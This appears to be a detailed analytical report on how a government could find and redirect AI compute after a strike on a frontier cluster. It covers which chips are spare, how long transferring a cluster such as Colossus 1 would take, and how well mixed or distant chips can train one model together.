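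The disruption caused by taking a rival's chips depends on which ones the government takes. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Taking the research half would have freed nearly 900,000 H100e without interrupting service to OpenAI's roughly one billion users, but it would have stopped most work on its next models. The public would have noticed the loss of the inference half much more, because it would have interrupted that service.

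Rented cloud capacity overlaps with this source, because OpenAI and Anthropic are cloud customers themselves. The best available picture of what other customers use comes from Google. About half of the AI compute Google had running at the end of 2025, or some 1.7 million H100e, went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that about a third of this served DeepMind's own Gemini models to businesses. That leaves roughly 1.1 million H100e for outside customers, including Anthropic, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 1.4 million. If these chips were redirected, the rest of the loss would fall on smaller AI developers and on companies that rent chips to run their own models.

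A large cloud can have very few customers. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. In early 2026, that customer and another, probably OpenAI, together provided 65%. Taking over a few large contracts would therefore free most of CoreWeave's chips. But Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some of the capacity it gets from specialist clouds to its own customers. Those customers may be the ones who lose service, rather than Microsoft, and a government might not know who they are until they do.

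Of the large sources of chips, recommender systems are probably the least harmful to draw on. They choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see online. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 830,000 of them served recommenders and other core business. Google's internal uses outside DeepMind, which include advertising, search, translation and maps, took perhaps another 730,000. Both figures are little better than informed guesses, and the range for Meta's is about 330,000 to 1.2 million.

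Only two companies would have to give up these chips, and people could tolerate worse video recommendations more easily than the loss of most other services. The companies would lose a lot of money, however. Meta's advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year, and the company credits AI recommendations with much of its recent growth. The chips may also be in smaller clusters than a frontier developer wants. Meta trains its recommendation models on "thousands" of GPUs. By late 2024 it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, but Epoch AI doubts that Meta shared it with the recommender teams.

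Much less is known about companies that run AI chips in their own data centers. SpaceX, Chinese companies and the five largest owners hold all but about a fifth of the compute sold by the end of 2025. The rest amounts to some 4 million H100e worldwide, whose owners include smaller cloud companies and businesses such as Tesla. This group is growing. Nvidia's five largest customers bought slightly more than half of its data center products in the quarter to January 2026, but its other customers increased their purchases faster, according to Epoch AI.

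Such owners are a poor source of chips for a single cluster. If each had 1,000 H100s, a government would need chips from a thousand owners to reach 1 million, and would end up with a thousand sites. The harm from taking their chips is also hard to predict, since it could range from a retailer losing a chatbot it might not miss much to a drug company losing months of research.

Inference fleets are spread across all of these owners, and some of the chips that serve a developer's models are not under its control. The compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models on its own cloud may be as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet, or over 400,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Anthropic's models on other companies' platforms account for roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. A developer that closed its own service to free up chips would not automatically get these chips too, because the cloud company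 may decide how to use them.

Taking inference chips would affect the most people, but it wouldn't have to cut them off. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, because new chips are especially good at this work. A country whose capacity had grown at that rate could give up three-quarters of it and still have slightly more than it had a year earlier. Demand has grown too, so companies would have to ration access, perhaps by putting hospitals and emergency services ahead of people making pictures. A government would need only a small part of the inference fleet to replace one cluster, and most users might notice little more than slower answers and tighter usage limits.

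### Whether any of these chips are spare

Chips were not cheap to rent for most of 2026, which suggests that not many were idle. By May, the price of a GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour) had risen about 30% that year, and Epoch AI thought the most likely cause was growth at OpenAI and Anthropic. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia GPU models by 17–21% on October 1.

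Even old chips have kept their value. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions at specialist clouds put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). One-year rentals had fallen to the low $2 range in 2024. The comparison is inexact because the contracts may differ in length. Still, the H100 is now two years older and two generations behind, and it would probably have become much cheaper if owners had been struggling to find users for it.

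Google's deal to rent GPUs from SpaceX is stronger evidence of scarcity. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, yet it agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month starting in October 2026, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. It would hardly have agreed to pay so much if it had a large number of idle chips.

The evidence on supply became mixed in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" that had appeared within weeks. In the week to November 28, the B300's rental price fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, but the B200's rose 4.7% to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Prices for the H100 and H200 also rose. A general glut would probably have lowered all four prices, and one week of falling prices for one chip is weak evidence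 of a lasting surplus. Still, unsold servers are the closest thing to a spare supply, because taking them would not interrupt anyone's service. They would need power, cooling and a network before they could train anything.

The 11 to 20 million H100e that may have been sold worldwide but not yet installed at the end of 2026 also have no current users. Their owners are counting on them, though. A tenth of this stock would be enough to replace a cluster of 1 million H100e. However, the chips are already on their way to particular buildings, so a government could gain more by redirecting a buyer's finished cluster than by collecting uninstalled chips.

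High prices mean that redirecting chips would displace existing users, though they don't prevent it. Renting 1 million H100s at $2.74 an hour would cost $2 billion a month, and 1 million H100e at the rate Google pays SpaceX would cost $3.3 billion a month. For comparison, OpenAI planned to spend about $4.2 billion a month on compute in 2026. A government could afford to outbid other customers for a while, but its demand would push the price up, and many of the chips are under contracts that run for years.

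### What nobody has counted

A list of clusters would help more than a better national total in working out how much compute a government could use. For each site, the list would need to give the chip models, the number of chips that share one scale-out network, the current user and the kind of work. Developers rarely disclose even the chips they have. Google has said that half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but not whether that means half of the power, the cost or the computing speed. Such a list would show whether the 23 to 29 million H100e left after a strike included twenty clusters big enough for frontier training or only three.

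Epoch AI's ownership estimates also do not show where each company keeps its chips, and its customs estimates do not identify the users. Nobody outside the companies can therefore work out how much of OpenAI's or Meta's compute is in the United States, or how much of the unidentified fifth belongs to American businesses with only a few racks each.

Data on how often chips are idle could change this assessment the most. Epoch AI counts a chip as used if a developer has it available, even if it is idle, and does not estimate idle time. Idle time can't be inferred from rental prices either, because customers pay for reserved chips whether or not they use them. If 5% of the American fleet were idle at any given time, that would be 1.2 to 1.5 million H100e, more than the lost cluster. But idle chips scattered over hundreds of sites would be of little use for pretraining. A government would have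 to move other customers' work onto them to free up one large cluster. To do that, it would need to know which jobs can move and how much of the idle capacity operators keep in reserve for failures and sudden demand.

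## How quickly a working cluster can change hands

A developer could probably take over another company's working cluster and resume a training run on it in two to eight weeks, if the owner cooperates and the developer's software already supports the chips. Two weeks fits the strike simulation's assumption of a transfer within a month, and even eight weeks is well below Delaney's six-month threshold for a successful attack. But no developer has published how long it took to transfer a frontier training run. The two-week estimate adds up the time for each step, and the eight-week estimate is based on the handover of SpaceX's Colossus 1 in 2026.

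### Clearing out the previous user

Stopping the work on a cluster takes minutes. The operator saves a checkpoint of each training job, then ends the job. It stops sending new requests to inference servers and lets them finish the current ones. Amazon already sells cheap, interruptible capacity and gives customers two minutes' warning before reclaiming it.

Most large customers have contracts that promise them far more notice, often months, but developers can give their own users less. On May 5, 2026, the night before Anthropic announced that it would use Colossus 1, xAI told its customers that it would shut down eight Grok models on May 15. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes a customer who had just spent time and money switching to one of these models. Willison also wonders whether xAI had been running them on Colossus 1. If so, the ten days' notice was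 part of the handover, but neither company has confirmed that they ran there.

The previous user also needs to get its data out before the operator wipes the machines. This can take longer than loading the new user's files, because a company may keep years of data at a site, while the new user needs only what its run will use. In an emergency, the operator could lock the old data and leave it in place if the storage has room for the new files too.

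Wiping the drives is quick. Many drives encrypt everything they store, so the operator can erase them in seconds by destroying the key. If the operator has to overwrite them instead, a server with 30 terabytes of storage that writes 10 gigabytes per second needs 50 minutes, and all the servers can do this at once. The operator then reinstalls the system software and replaces every password and access key. Checking the firmware, the software built into chips, drives and network cards, takes longer. Tampered firmware can survive an ordinary wipe, so a government that had just been attacked would have good reason to check it. Two or three days seems a realistic estimate for the whole step if the operator has prepared for it.

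The new developer also has a security problem, because its unreleased model would be in a building that a competitor may own, with the competitor's technicians looking after the machines. The developer might insist on its own guards, or on encrypting the weights whenever they leave the chips. This risk need not prevent a transfer, since Anthropic accepted a similar one when it rented Colossus 1 from a rival.

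### Copying in the model and its data

DeepSeek-V3's files take under two hours to copy, but a frontier model can be much larger. Suppose a developer is training a model with 5 trillion weights, about seven times as many. At 12 bytes per weight, the checkpoint takes up 60 terabytes. The training data consist of 50 trillion tokens of text, or 200 terabytes, and 10,000 terabytes of images and video. Long-distance links rarely reach their rated speed, so assume they manage 70% of it:

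time = size in bits ÷ (rated speed × 0.7)

The checkpoint is 4.8 × 10^14 bits. A link rated at 100 gigabits per second but carrying 7 × 10^10 bits per second transfers it in about 6,900 seconds, or 1.9 hours.

| Files | Size (terabytes) | One 100-gigabit link | Ten such links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 60 | 1.9 hours | 11 minutes |
| Text | 200 | 6.3 hours | 38 minutes |
| Images and video | 10,000 | 13 days | 32 hours |

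The images and video take 13 days to arrive, but the developer can start training before then. Developers usually fix the order in which a run reads its data, so they can send the files in that order. If the run has 100 days left and reads everything once, it needs about 100 terabytes a day, and a single link delivers about 750. Training could begin after five hours, once the checkpoint and the first day's data have arrived.

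A site built only for training may have a slower connection to the outside world. At 10 gigabits per second, the checkpoint would take 19 hours to transfer and the images and video more than four months, too slow to keep up with the run. The developer could instead send those files by road on about 330 drives of 30 terabytes each, although filling and emptying the drives would add several days.

### Adapting the software and testing the machines

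The amount of software work depends mostly on the make of chip. If both clusters use Nvidia GPUs, most of the training code stays the same. Engineers have to connect it to the new site's storage and job scheduler, match the versions of the supporting software, and work out again how to divide the model among the chips. A checkpoint is often saved in thousands of pieces based on how the old cluster divided the model, so it may have to be split differently for a cluster with a different layout. Developers have tools for this because they often change the number of chips in a run. The software work would probably take between a few days and a week.

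Switching from Nvidia GPUs to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium takes much more work. Each make needs its own compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, and engineers often hand-write the code for the most heavily used calculations to suit one make. A developer that had never used the other chips would probably need months to switch. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on all three makes, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, so it could use many more of the surviving clusters than a developer that had used only one.

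If the replacement cluster is similar to the destroyed one, testing is likely to take longer than any other step. Technicians run calculations with known answers on every chip to find any that make mistakes without reporting a fault. They then test the links between chips in larger and larger groups, from one server up to the whole cluster, because some network faults appear only under full load.

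Meta reported that unexpected faults interrupted its training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 200,000 GPUs would stop about every 15 minutes. A cluster that has been running for a year or two has an advantage because its technicians have already replaced the parts that failed early and know which machines are unreliable. But an inference fleet may still have undetected faults, because its servers seldom need to exchange much data across the building.

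Once the cluster passes, the engineers load the checkpoint and repeat some training steps that were recorded at the old site. If the model's error matches the records, they let the run continue. If it doesn't, they have to find out whether a faulty chip, a software mistake or a harmless difference in rounding caused the mismatch. They may need several more days to bring the run up to a reasonable speed.

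A transfer between similar clusters would take about two weeks: two or three days for clearing and wiping, about a week for software and most of the tests, and a few more days for full-scale tests and the restart. Copying can happen during the same period. As a rough check, Nvidia reported that xAI started training on Colossus 1 only 19 days after the first rack arrived in 2024. Those 19 days included installing hardware, which a redirected cluster already has, but the first training jobs may not have used every chip.

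### The handover of Colossus 1

Colossus 1, in Memphis, is the closest real case of a frontier cluster changing hands. xAI built it in 122 days. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, September 2025) still ranked it as the largest single cluster in full operation, excluding Google's linked data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, it has about 276,000 H100e, a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity.

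On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use the whole site, with more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, "within the month". Neither company has published the date this happened. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user from June 1, but it bases that date only on the announcement. Its satellite images show no major change at the site by mid-June, but they can't show whose software was running inside.

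SpaceX's IPO filing suggests a slower start. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, capacity would build up during May and June, and Anthropic would pay a reduced fee until the build-up was complete. By then the deal also covered part of Colossus 2. Tom Brown of Anthropic wrote on May 20 that the company would add chips there throughout June (HotHardware, *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*), so the June build-up may have been mostly at the second site. If both companies kept to their plans, Anthropic had all of Colossus 1 between four and eight weeks after the announcement.

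Later revenue figures make a long delay unlikely. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from SpaceX's accounts that one unnamed customer paid about $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter, more than the full fee in the original deal. Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic.

Four to eight weeks is only a rough measure of how long the technical work takes. The companies were not responding to an emergency, so they may have taken longer than they needed to. But they had been negotiating before May 6 and could have started preparing during those talks.

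The circumstances were also much easier than they would be after a strike. SpaceX wanted to rent out the site. It had computing power that its Grok models were not using, and a paying customer would improve its accounts before the stock market listing, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Elon Musk said SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus 2, so it may have mostly cleared out of the site before the deal. An owner still training on its only large cluster would have much more to move and good reason to go slowly.

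Anthropic also said the capacity would serve its subscribers. Serving is easier to start than pretraining because each group of servers can begin work as soon as it is ready. If a tenth of the site had needed repairs on June 1, Anthropic could have used the rest without much difficulty. A training run could have left out the same servers, but only after engineers had divided the model among the remaining chips and tested the links between them.

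Sources disagree on whether Colossus 1 was still suitable for frontier training. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports an analysis by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, which attributes xAI's use of only 11% of its chips' potential to the mixture of three GPU generations. Axios gives the same 11% for all of xAI's chips and notes that a lack of demand may explain part of the low use. In February 2025, before the newest generation arrived, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs at the site. A new developer could probably train on the older chips alone, although The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) reports network problems that made it hard to combine the site with SpaceX's others.

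### The price and the way out

Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The deal covered about 325,000 GPUs at the two sites, so the price was roughly $5.27 per GPU-hour, less than half what Google later agreed to pay SpaceX.

After the first three months, either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and said of the site that "we might need it back at some point". SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left. This statement is weak evidence that the technical transfer would be quick. SpaceX was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic's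 money, so "easily" refers to finding another customer.

The companies have since expanded the arrangement and made it harder to leave. Under terms Anthropic disclosed in October, it may spend up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can give the required 90 days' notice on the first of the two current agreements until January 2027, or on the second until March.

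A contract can delay a handover for much longer than the technical work takes. If SpaceX lost Colossus 2 in December 2026, the contract would prevent it from reclaiming Colossus 1 before April 2027 unless Anthropic agreed to leave sooner. SpaceX would own a suitable cluster and have the people to run it, but would have to wait four months to begin about two weeks of work. Whether a government could override the contract is a legal question.

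Either company could also use the exit clause to bargain. In November, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could end the deal during a shortage and offer the same chips at two or three times the price, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Musk replied that the clause worked both ways, because SpaceX would earn less if computing became cheap. A strike on a leading cluster would create the kind of shortage Palihapitiya described.

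Anthropic may be willing to give up some rented capacity anyway. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which cost significantly more than comparable long-term capacity. It plans to switch to long-term capacity as new data centers open. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX agreements first, though this is an inference from the price and the exit clause. A cluster between tenants would be the easiest to redirect because nobody would have to leave.

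### Moving customers out of Amazon's damaged data centers

The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain show how a cloud company's customers coped with losing the buildings. The first strike came in early March 2026, and others followed over the next month. Fires, shock waves and water from the fire suppression systems ruined equipment that had not been hit directly, and cooling systems broke down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

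Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), told customers in the UAE to move whatever they could still reach to other regions and restore the rest from remote backups. It expected repairs to take several months. On September 15, about six months after the first strikes, it announced that it could not recover anything customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports that Amazon could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE.

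At that point, AWS was still working on the other damaged zones in the UAE and replacing the infrastructure it had lost. It promised an update "in the coming months" but gave no date for the return of service. Most customers had already set up again in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that was still accessible, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

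Moving was possible because ordinary cloud customers can usually run on standard servers, which AWS has in dozens of regions. A bank's payment system might need a few hundred servers. The bank can move one service at a time, starting with the most urgent, and accept slower responses for a while. Thousands of customers can move this way to different regions, so no single region needs enough capacity for all of them.

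Cloud companies don't keep enough accelerators free in one place for a frontier training run, and the run can't start until it has nearly all the accelerators it needs. A bank that gets half the servers it wants can keep its most important services going, but a developer that gets half the chips for a pretraining run has to divide the model differently across them and then takes about twice as long to finish.

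Some AWS customers had no surviving copy of their data, even though they may have thought they did. AWS divides each region into zones, with separate buildings and power supplies, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the strikes in Bahrain damaged several zones at once, which was more than AWS had designed its services to withstand. A developer that stores its spare checkpoint in another building nearby is taking the same risk, so it needs at least one copy in a different part of the country.

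The repairs also took much longer than AWS had first suggested. The fighting and the chip shortage probably slowed them, and a country repairing a site on its own territory might be faster. Even so, redirecting a working building in two months is much faster than repairing a destroyed one that is still out of service after six.

### A drill that would measure the real time

A government could get a reliable figure for how long a transfer takes by rehearsing one. It would choose a working cluster of perhaps 50,000 GPUs, a developer that had never used it, and an old model whose training records the developer had kept. It would measure the time from its order until the developer had trained the model for three days at close to the developer's usual speed per chip, with an error that matched the old records.

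The most useful result would be the time each step took. If the previous user took nine days to leave and the tests took four, better testing tools would hardly help. The people involved should get no warning, because much of the delay in a real handover may come from small problems such as a missing password, an engineer on leave, or cooling controls that only one contractor understands. A tabletop exercise would miss most of these, although it could show how long officials take to decide which cluster to use.

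At the Colossus price, using 50,000 GPUs for two weeks would cost about $89 million, plus whatever the displaced users lost. A drill with 1,000 GPUs would cost less than $2 million. It would test the clearing, copying and software steps fairly well, but not the network faults that appear only in a very large cluster. Repeating the large drill with the same teams would show how much of the first result was due to inexperience. A third drill on another make of chip would test the guess that switching makes takes months.

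Ordinary lease changes are a cheaper source of data. When a large lease ends and one company replaces another in a cluster, both could record when they finished each step. The SpaceX agreements might provide such a case in spring 2027. Handovers between willing companies would still show a government only the shortest plausible time. To find out how much time an unwilling owner could add, the drill would have to let the owner's managers and lawyers use every delay the law allows.

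## Which chips can train one model together

A developer that takes over one intact cluster gets chips that already work together. If no surviving cluster is large enough, it has to combine chips of different ages, makes or locations. Engineers have combined different chips within one building, losing between almost none and about a quarter of the chips' speed. Spreading a training run over distant sites also works, but the published tests used far less computation than a frontier model needs.

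### How developers divide a training run

A frontier model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide the work among chips using up to four methods at once. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model whose dimensions show how much data each method sends between chips. The model has 100 billion weights in 96 layers, which process text in sequence, and it represents each token as 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, each layer passes 67 megabytes to the next for a passage of 4,096 tokens.

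In data parallelism, each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and calculates its own changes to the weights, called gradients. The groups then average their gradients. This model's gradients take up 200 gigabytes, and the groups exchange them once per training step, no matter how much text they processed in that step.

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers, in order, among different chips. Each chip sends 67 megabytes to the next for every passage, and the same amount comes back when the chips calculate the gradients. This is light traffic, but one slow chip delays all the others.

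Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer among several chips, which must combine their results before any of them can continue. This takes two exchanges per layer while the model processes the text and two more while it computes the gradients, or 384 across all 96 layers. In a group of eight, each chip sends about 117 megabytes per exchange and about 45 gigabytes for the whole passage.

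Expert parallelism is for models that contain many specialized parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256 in most of its layers. Different chips hold different experts, so the chips have to send each token to the experts it needs and get the results back before the next layer can start. DeepSeek spread the experts over eight servers but sent each token to at most four, which limited traffic on the slower network between servers.

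The table shows how long the 45 gigabytes of tensor traffic would take on different links.

| Link | Speed per GPU, one way | Time for one passage |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink in a Vera Rubin rack | 1,800 GB/s | 0.025 seconds |
| NVLink in an H100 or H200 server | 450 GB/s | 0.1 seconds |
| 400-gigabit card on the scale-out network | 50 GB/s | 0.9 seconds |
| One wavelength of a 1,000 km fiber, shared by 10,000 GPUs | 0.01 GB/s | 72 minutes |

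*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the speeds for the H200 server and its network cards. The fiber figure comes from *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026), which simulates one wavelength of light carrying 52 billion 16-bit numbers per second, or about 830 gigabits.

Eight H100s running at 40% utilization need about 0.8 seconds for the calculations on this passage. Communication over NVLink adds 0.1 seconds, while using the scale-out network instead would more than double the total. Tensor traffic therefore has to stay inside a scale-up domain, and most expert traffic should too. Long distances also add a delay that extra bandwidth can't remove. Light takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer in fiber, so 384 round trips over 1,000 kilometers would take 3.8 seconds, not counting the time to transmit the data.

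Sending gradients requires much less of the network. Suppose 64 H100s hold each copy of the model and four copies share a batch of 2 million tokens. A step takes about 12 seconds, and each chip needs only about 0.1 seconds to send its part of the gradients through its network card. It can send most of them while it is still calculating.

### Mixing GPU generations and memory sizes

Nvidia GPUs of different generations can train together using the same basic software, but the older ones can slow down the newer ones. In *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* (2025), one of the two main types of layer took three to four times as long on an A100 as on an H100, and the other took up to 1.9 times as long.

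How much speed a mixed cluster loses depends largely on how engineers divide the work. Suppose a tenth of a cluster's chips are half as fast as the rest. If every chip gets an equal share, the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones, and the cluster runs at 50% of the speed it would reach if all its chips were fast. It would reach 90% without the slow chips, and 95% if each chip's share were proportional to its speed. A government that adds a few old chips to a modern cluster would therefore gain very little even with proportional shares, and could slow training a lot with equal ones.

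Software that plans how to divide the work among different chips can recover much of the speed lost by mixing them, though usually not all of it. In *HARP* (2025), a mixed cluster with 93% of a uniform cluster's peak speed trained 82.7% as fast, about 11% slower than its peak speed would predict. In another test, a mixed cluster outperformed all the uniform ones because it had more total memory.

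The best evidence at a larger scale comes from Tang and colleagues, who combined 256 chips of each of four unnamed types. With a batch of 2 million tokens, the 1,024 chips trained at 77% of the sum of the speeds that the four types reached separately. With a batch four times as large, they reached 104%, because the planning program could assign the layers that need the most memory to the chips that have the most.

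The lower figure is the better guide to resuming an interrupted run. Beyond a certain batch size, the model learns less per token from larger batches, so a developer can't quadruple the batch just to suit its new hardware. Careful planning mattered here too. In a test with two of the chip types, Tang and colleagues found that each step took 26% longer when the layers were divided evenly than with their best division.

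Memory can matter more than peak speed. One of the four chips had at least 1.5 times the peak speed of an A100 but only 32 gigabytes of memory. It processed 27% fewer tokens per second than a chip with a lower peak speed than an A100 but 96 gigabytes of memory. An H100e count would have wrongly ranked the first chip above the second.

### Mixing networks and makes of chip

InfiniBand and Ethernet can both support large training runs. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model over Ethernet, and Tang and colleagues also used Ethernet to train on their mixed chips. But an InfiniBand cluster's switches can't connect directly to an Ethernet cluster's. Many recent Nvidia network cards work with either, so technicians could convert one cluster to match the other if they had enough new switches. They could also leave both networks as they are, keep the heavy traffic inside each one, and exchange only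 gradients through a gateway.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are harder to combine with GPUs. Each make has its own direct links between chips, and no cable connects those links to NVLink. Data between makes has to go through the servers' network cards, which rules out tensor parallelism between them but still allows pipeline and data parallelism. The developer also needs communication software that works with both makes. Separate training code for Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, which Anthropic has, helps but isn't enough to make the three work together in one run.

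Hu and colleagues connected a server with eight Nvidia H200s to one with eight AMD MI325Xs and trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. The pair reached 94% and 98% of the Nvidia server's speed, evidently measured per GPU. The AMD server alone was slightly slower than the pair, so mixing the two makes slowed training by 2% or less. But training often froze during development, and they had to do a lot of debugging to make it stable.

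Two servers with chips of nearly equal speed make an easy test. *HetCCL* (2026), which presents another communication library for chips from different makers, reports tests on up to eight servers. Doubling the cluster from four to eight servers, with the same mix of chips, made training at most 51% faster, about half the 100% gain that perfect scaling would give. The paper predicts that communication will take up a larger share of training time in bigger clusters.

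Chips from different makers also round numbers differently. Tang and colleagues trained a model with 20 billion weights for 300 steps on each of their four chips. The model's error differed from its error on Nvidia A100s by an average of 0.4 to 1.2%, within the 1.5% limit they had set. A developer resuming a valuable run would need to check that such differences stayed small over many thousands of steps.

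### Training on inference servers

Inference servers often have fast links between their own GPUs but slow links to other servers. A training server with eight GPUs typically has eight 400-gigabit network cards. An inference server with a single 100-gigabit card has one thirty-second of that bandwidth, so a gradient exchange that takes 0.1 seconds in a training cluster would take more than 3 seconds. To use such servers for ordinary pretraining, technicians would have to install new cards, cables and switches.

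A single server is also too small to train a frontier model. A model with a trillion weights needs about 12 terabytes of memory for its weights and running averages, and more for the calculations. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so it would take at least 19 of them, closely connected, to hold one copy. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20 terabytes, so one rack could be enough. A fleet of new racks is therefore much more useful for training than a fleet of old servers with the same H100e total, even if the network between the racks is poor.

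### What went wrong in Memphis

SpaceX's attempt to join its Memphis-area data centers is the closest real case of combining large clusters that differ in age and location. The Next Web reported that the attempt failed, but its report repeats a Bloomberg article, *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026), so the two count as one source. Ludlow relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and SpaceX did not respond to his request for comment.

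According to these people, SpaceX planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses together but had delays connecting Colossus 1 to the other two, which are more than 10 miles away. An aging network made the delays worse. Colossus 1 also mixed GPU generations, while the newer sites had mostly Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. SpaceX decided the site was worth more as a rental than as part of the larger cluster.

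The trouble more likely comes from too little capacity between the sites, the old network inside Colossus 1 and its mixed chips than from distance. Distance alone can't explain it, because a signal covers 10 miles of fiber and returns in about 0.16 milliseconds, while a training step lasts several seconds. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights at two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

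A government would face the same problems with a commandeered fleet. SpaceX gave up even though it owned all three sites and could choose its own schedule. But a developer that had just lost its main cluster would have more reason to keep trying.

### Exchanging gradients between sites

Suppose two surviving sites share the training of a trillion-weight model. Each has a full copy, and each step takes 10 seconds to calculate. At two bytes per weight, each site has to send the other 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, of gradients:

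time per exchange = 16 trillion bits ÷ link speed

Exchanging updates over a single wavelength at 830 gigabits per second takes 19 seconds. If the chips wait for the exchange at every step, they calculate for 10 seconds out of every 29, or 34% of the time. If they exchange updates only every 200 steps, they calculate for 2,000 seconds between exchanges, or 99% of the time.

| Link between the sites | Time per exchange | Chips busy, exchange at every step | Chips busy, exchange every 200 steps |
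|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 0.6% | 56% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 6% | 93% |
| One wavelength (830 gigabits per second) | 19 seconds | 34% | 99% |
| A full fiber pair (51 terabits per second) | 0.3 seconds | 97% | Nearly 100% |

If the two sites had a pair of fibers to themselves, they could train almost as if they were one cluster. This assumes, as Epoch AI does, that the pair carries 64 channels at 800 gigabits per second each. Sending fewer bits per number also helps. In Reddy's simulation, a 5-bit format cuts the 19 seconds to about 6.

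Epoch AI analyzed a much larger case, in which 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer network train a model with 72 trillion weights. Exchanging gradients at every step would slow training by at most 5%. The network would need 6,000 terabits per second between neighboring sites and would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. But most of that money would go to laying new fiber, and Epoch AI expects the permits for construction across state lines to be complicated. After a strike, a government would therefore have to start with existing fiber.

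*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), from the fiber manufacturer Corning, concludes from simulations that the delay over tens to hundreds of kilometers can leave GPUs waiting for a significant part of the time. Epoch AI's more optimistic estimate assumes a single round trip per step. Software that sends the gradients in many small pieces, one after another, might incur the delay many times, which could explain the difference.

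Some sites may not be worth including in a training run. *GeoTrain* (2026) simulated three sites, one with weaker GPUs and slower links than the others. Both planning programs it tested left that site out, even when the delay between sites was only 0.1 milliseconds. A government that counts every surviving cluster would overstate the computing power a single run can use.

### Training with fewer exchanges

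Most low-communication training builds on DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site starts with the same weights, trains by itself for a number of steps, and then reports how its weights have changed:

average change = sum of all the sites' changes ÷ number of sites

The sites apply this average to the shared weights, adjusting for the direction of earlier changes, and start the next round from the result. Unlike in ordinary training, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of text.

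The newest version of Google's DiLoCo training method lets the sites run at different speeds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the model into 24 parts. The sites exchange one part at each step while their chips keep calculating. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and waits briefly for the others.

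*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights on eight groups of chips in four American regions. The groups were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which the paper describes as relatively achievable with existing internet connections between data centers. Training ran at about the same speed as in a single building. Ordinary training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, although Google had not tried to give the ordinary method more bandwidth.

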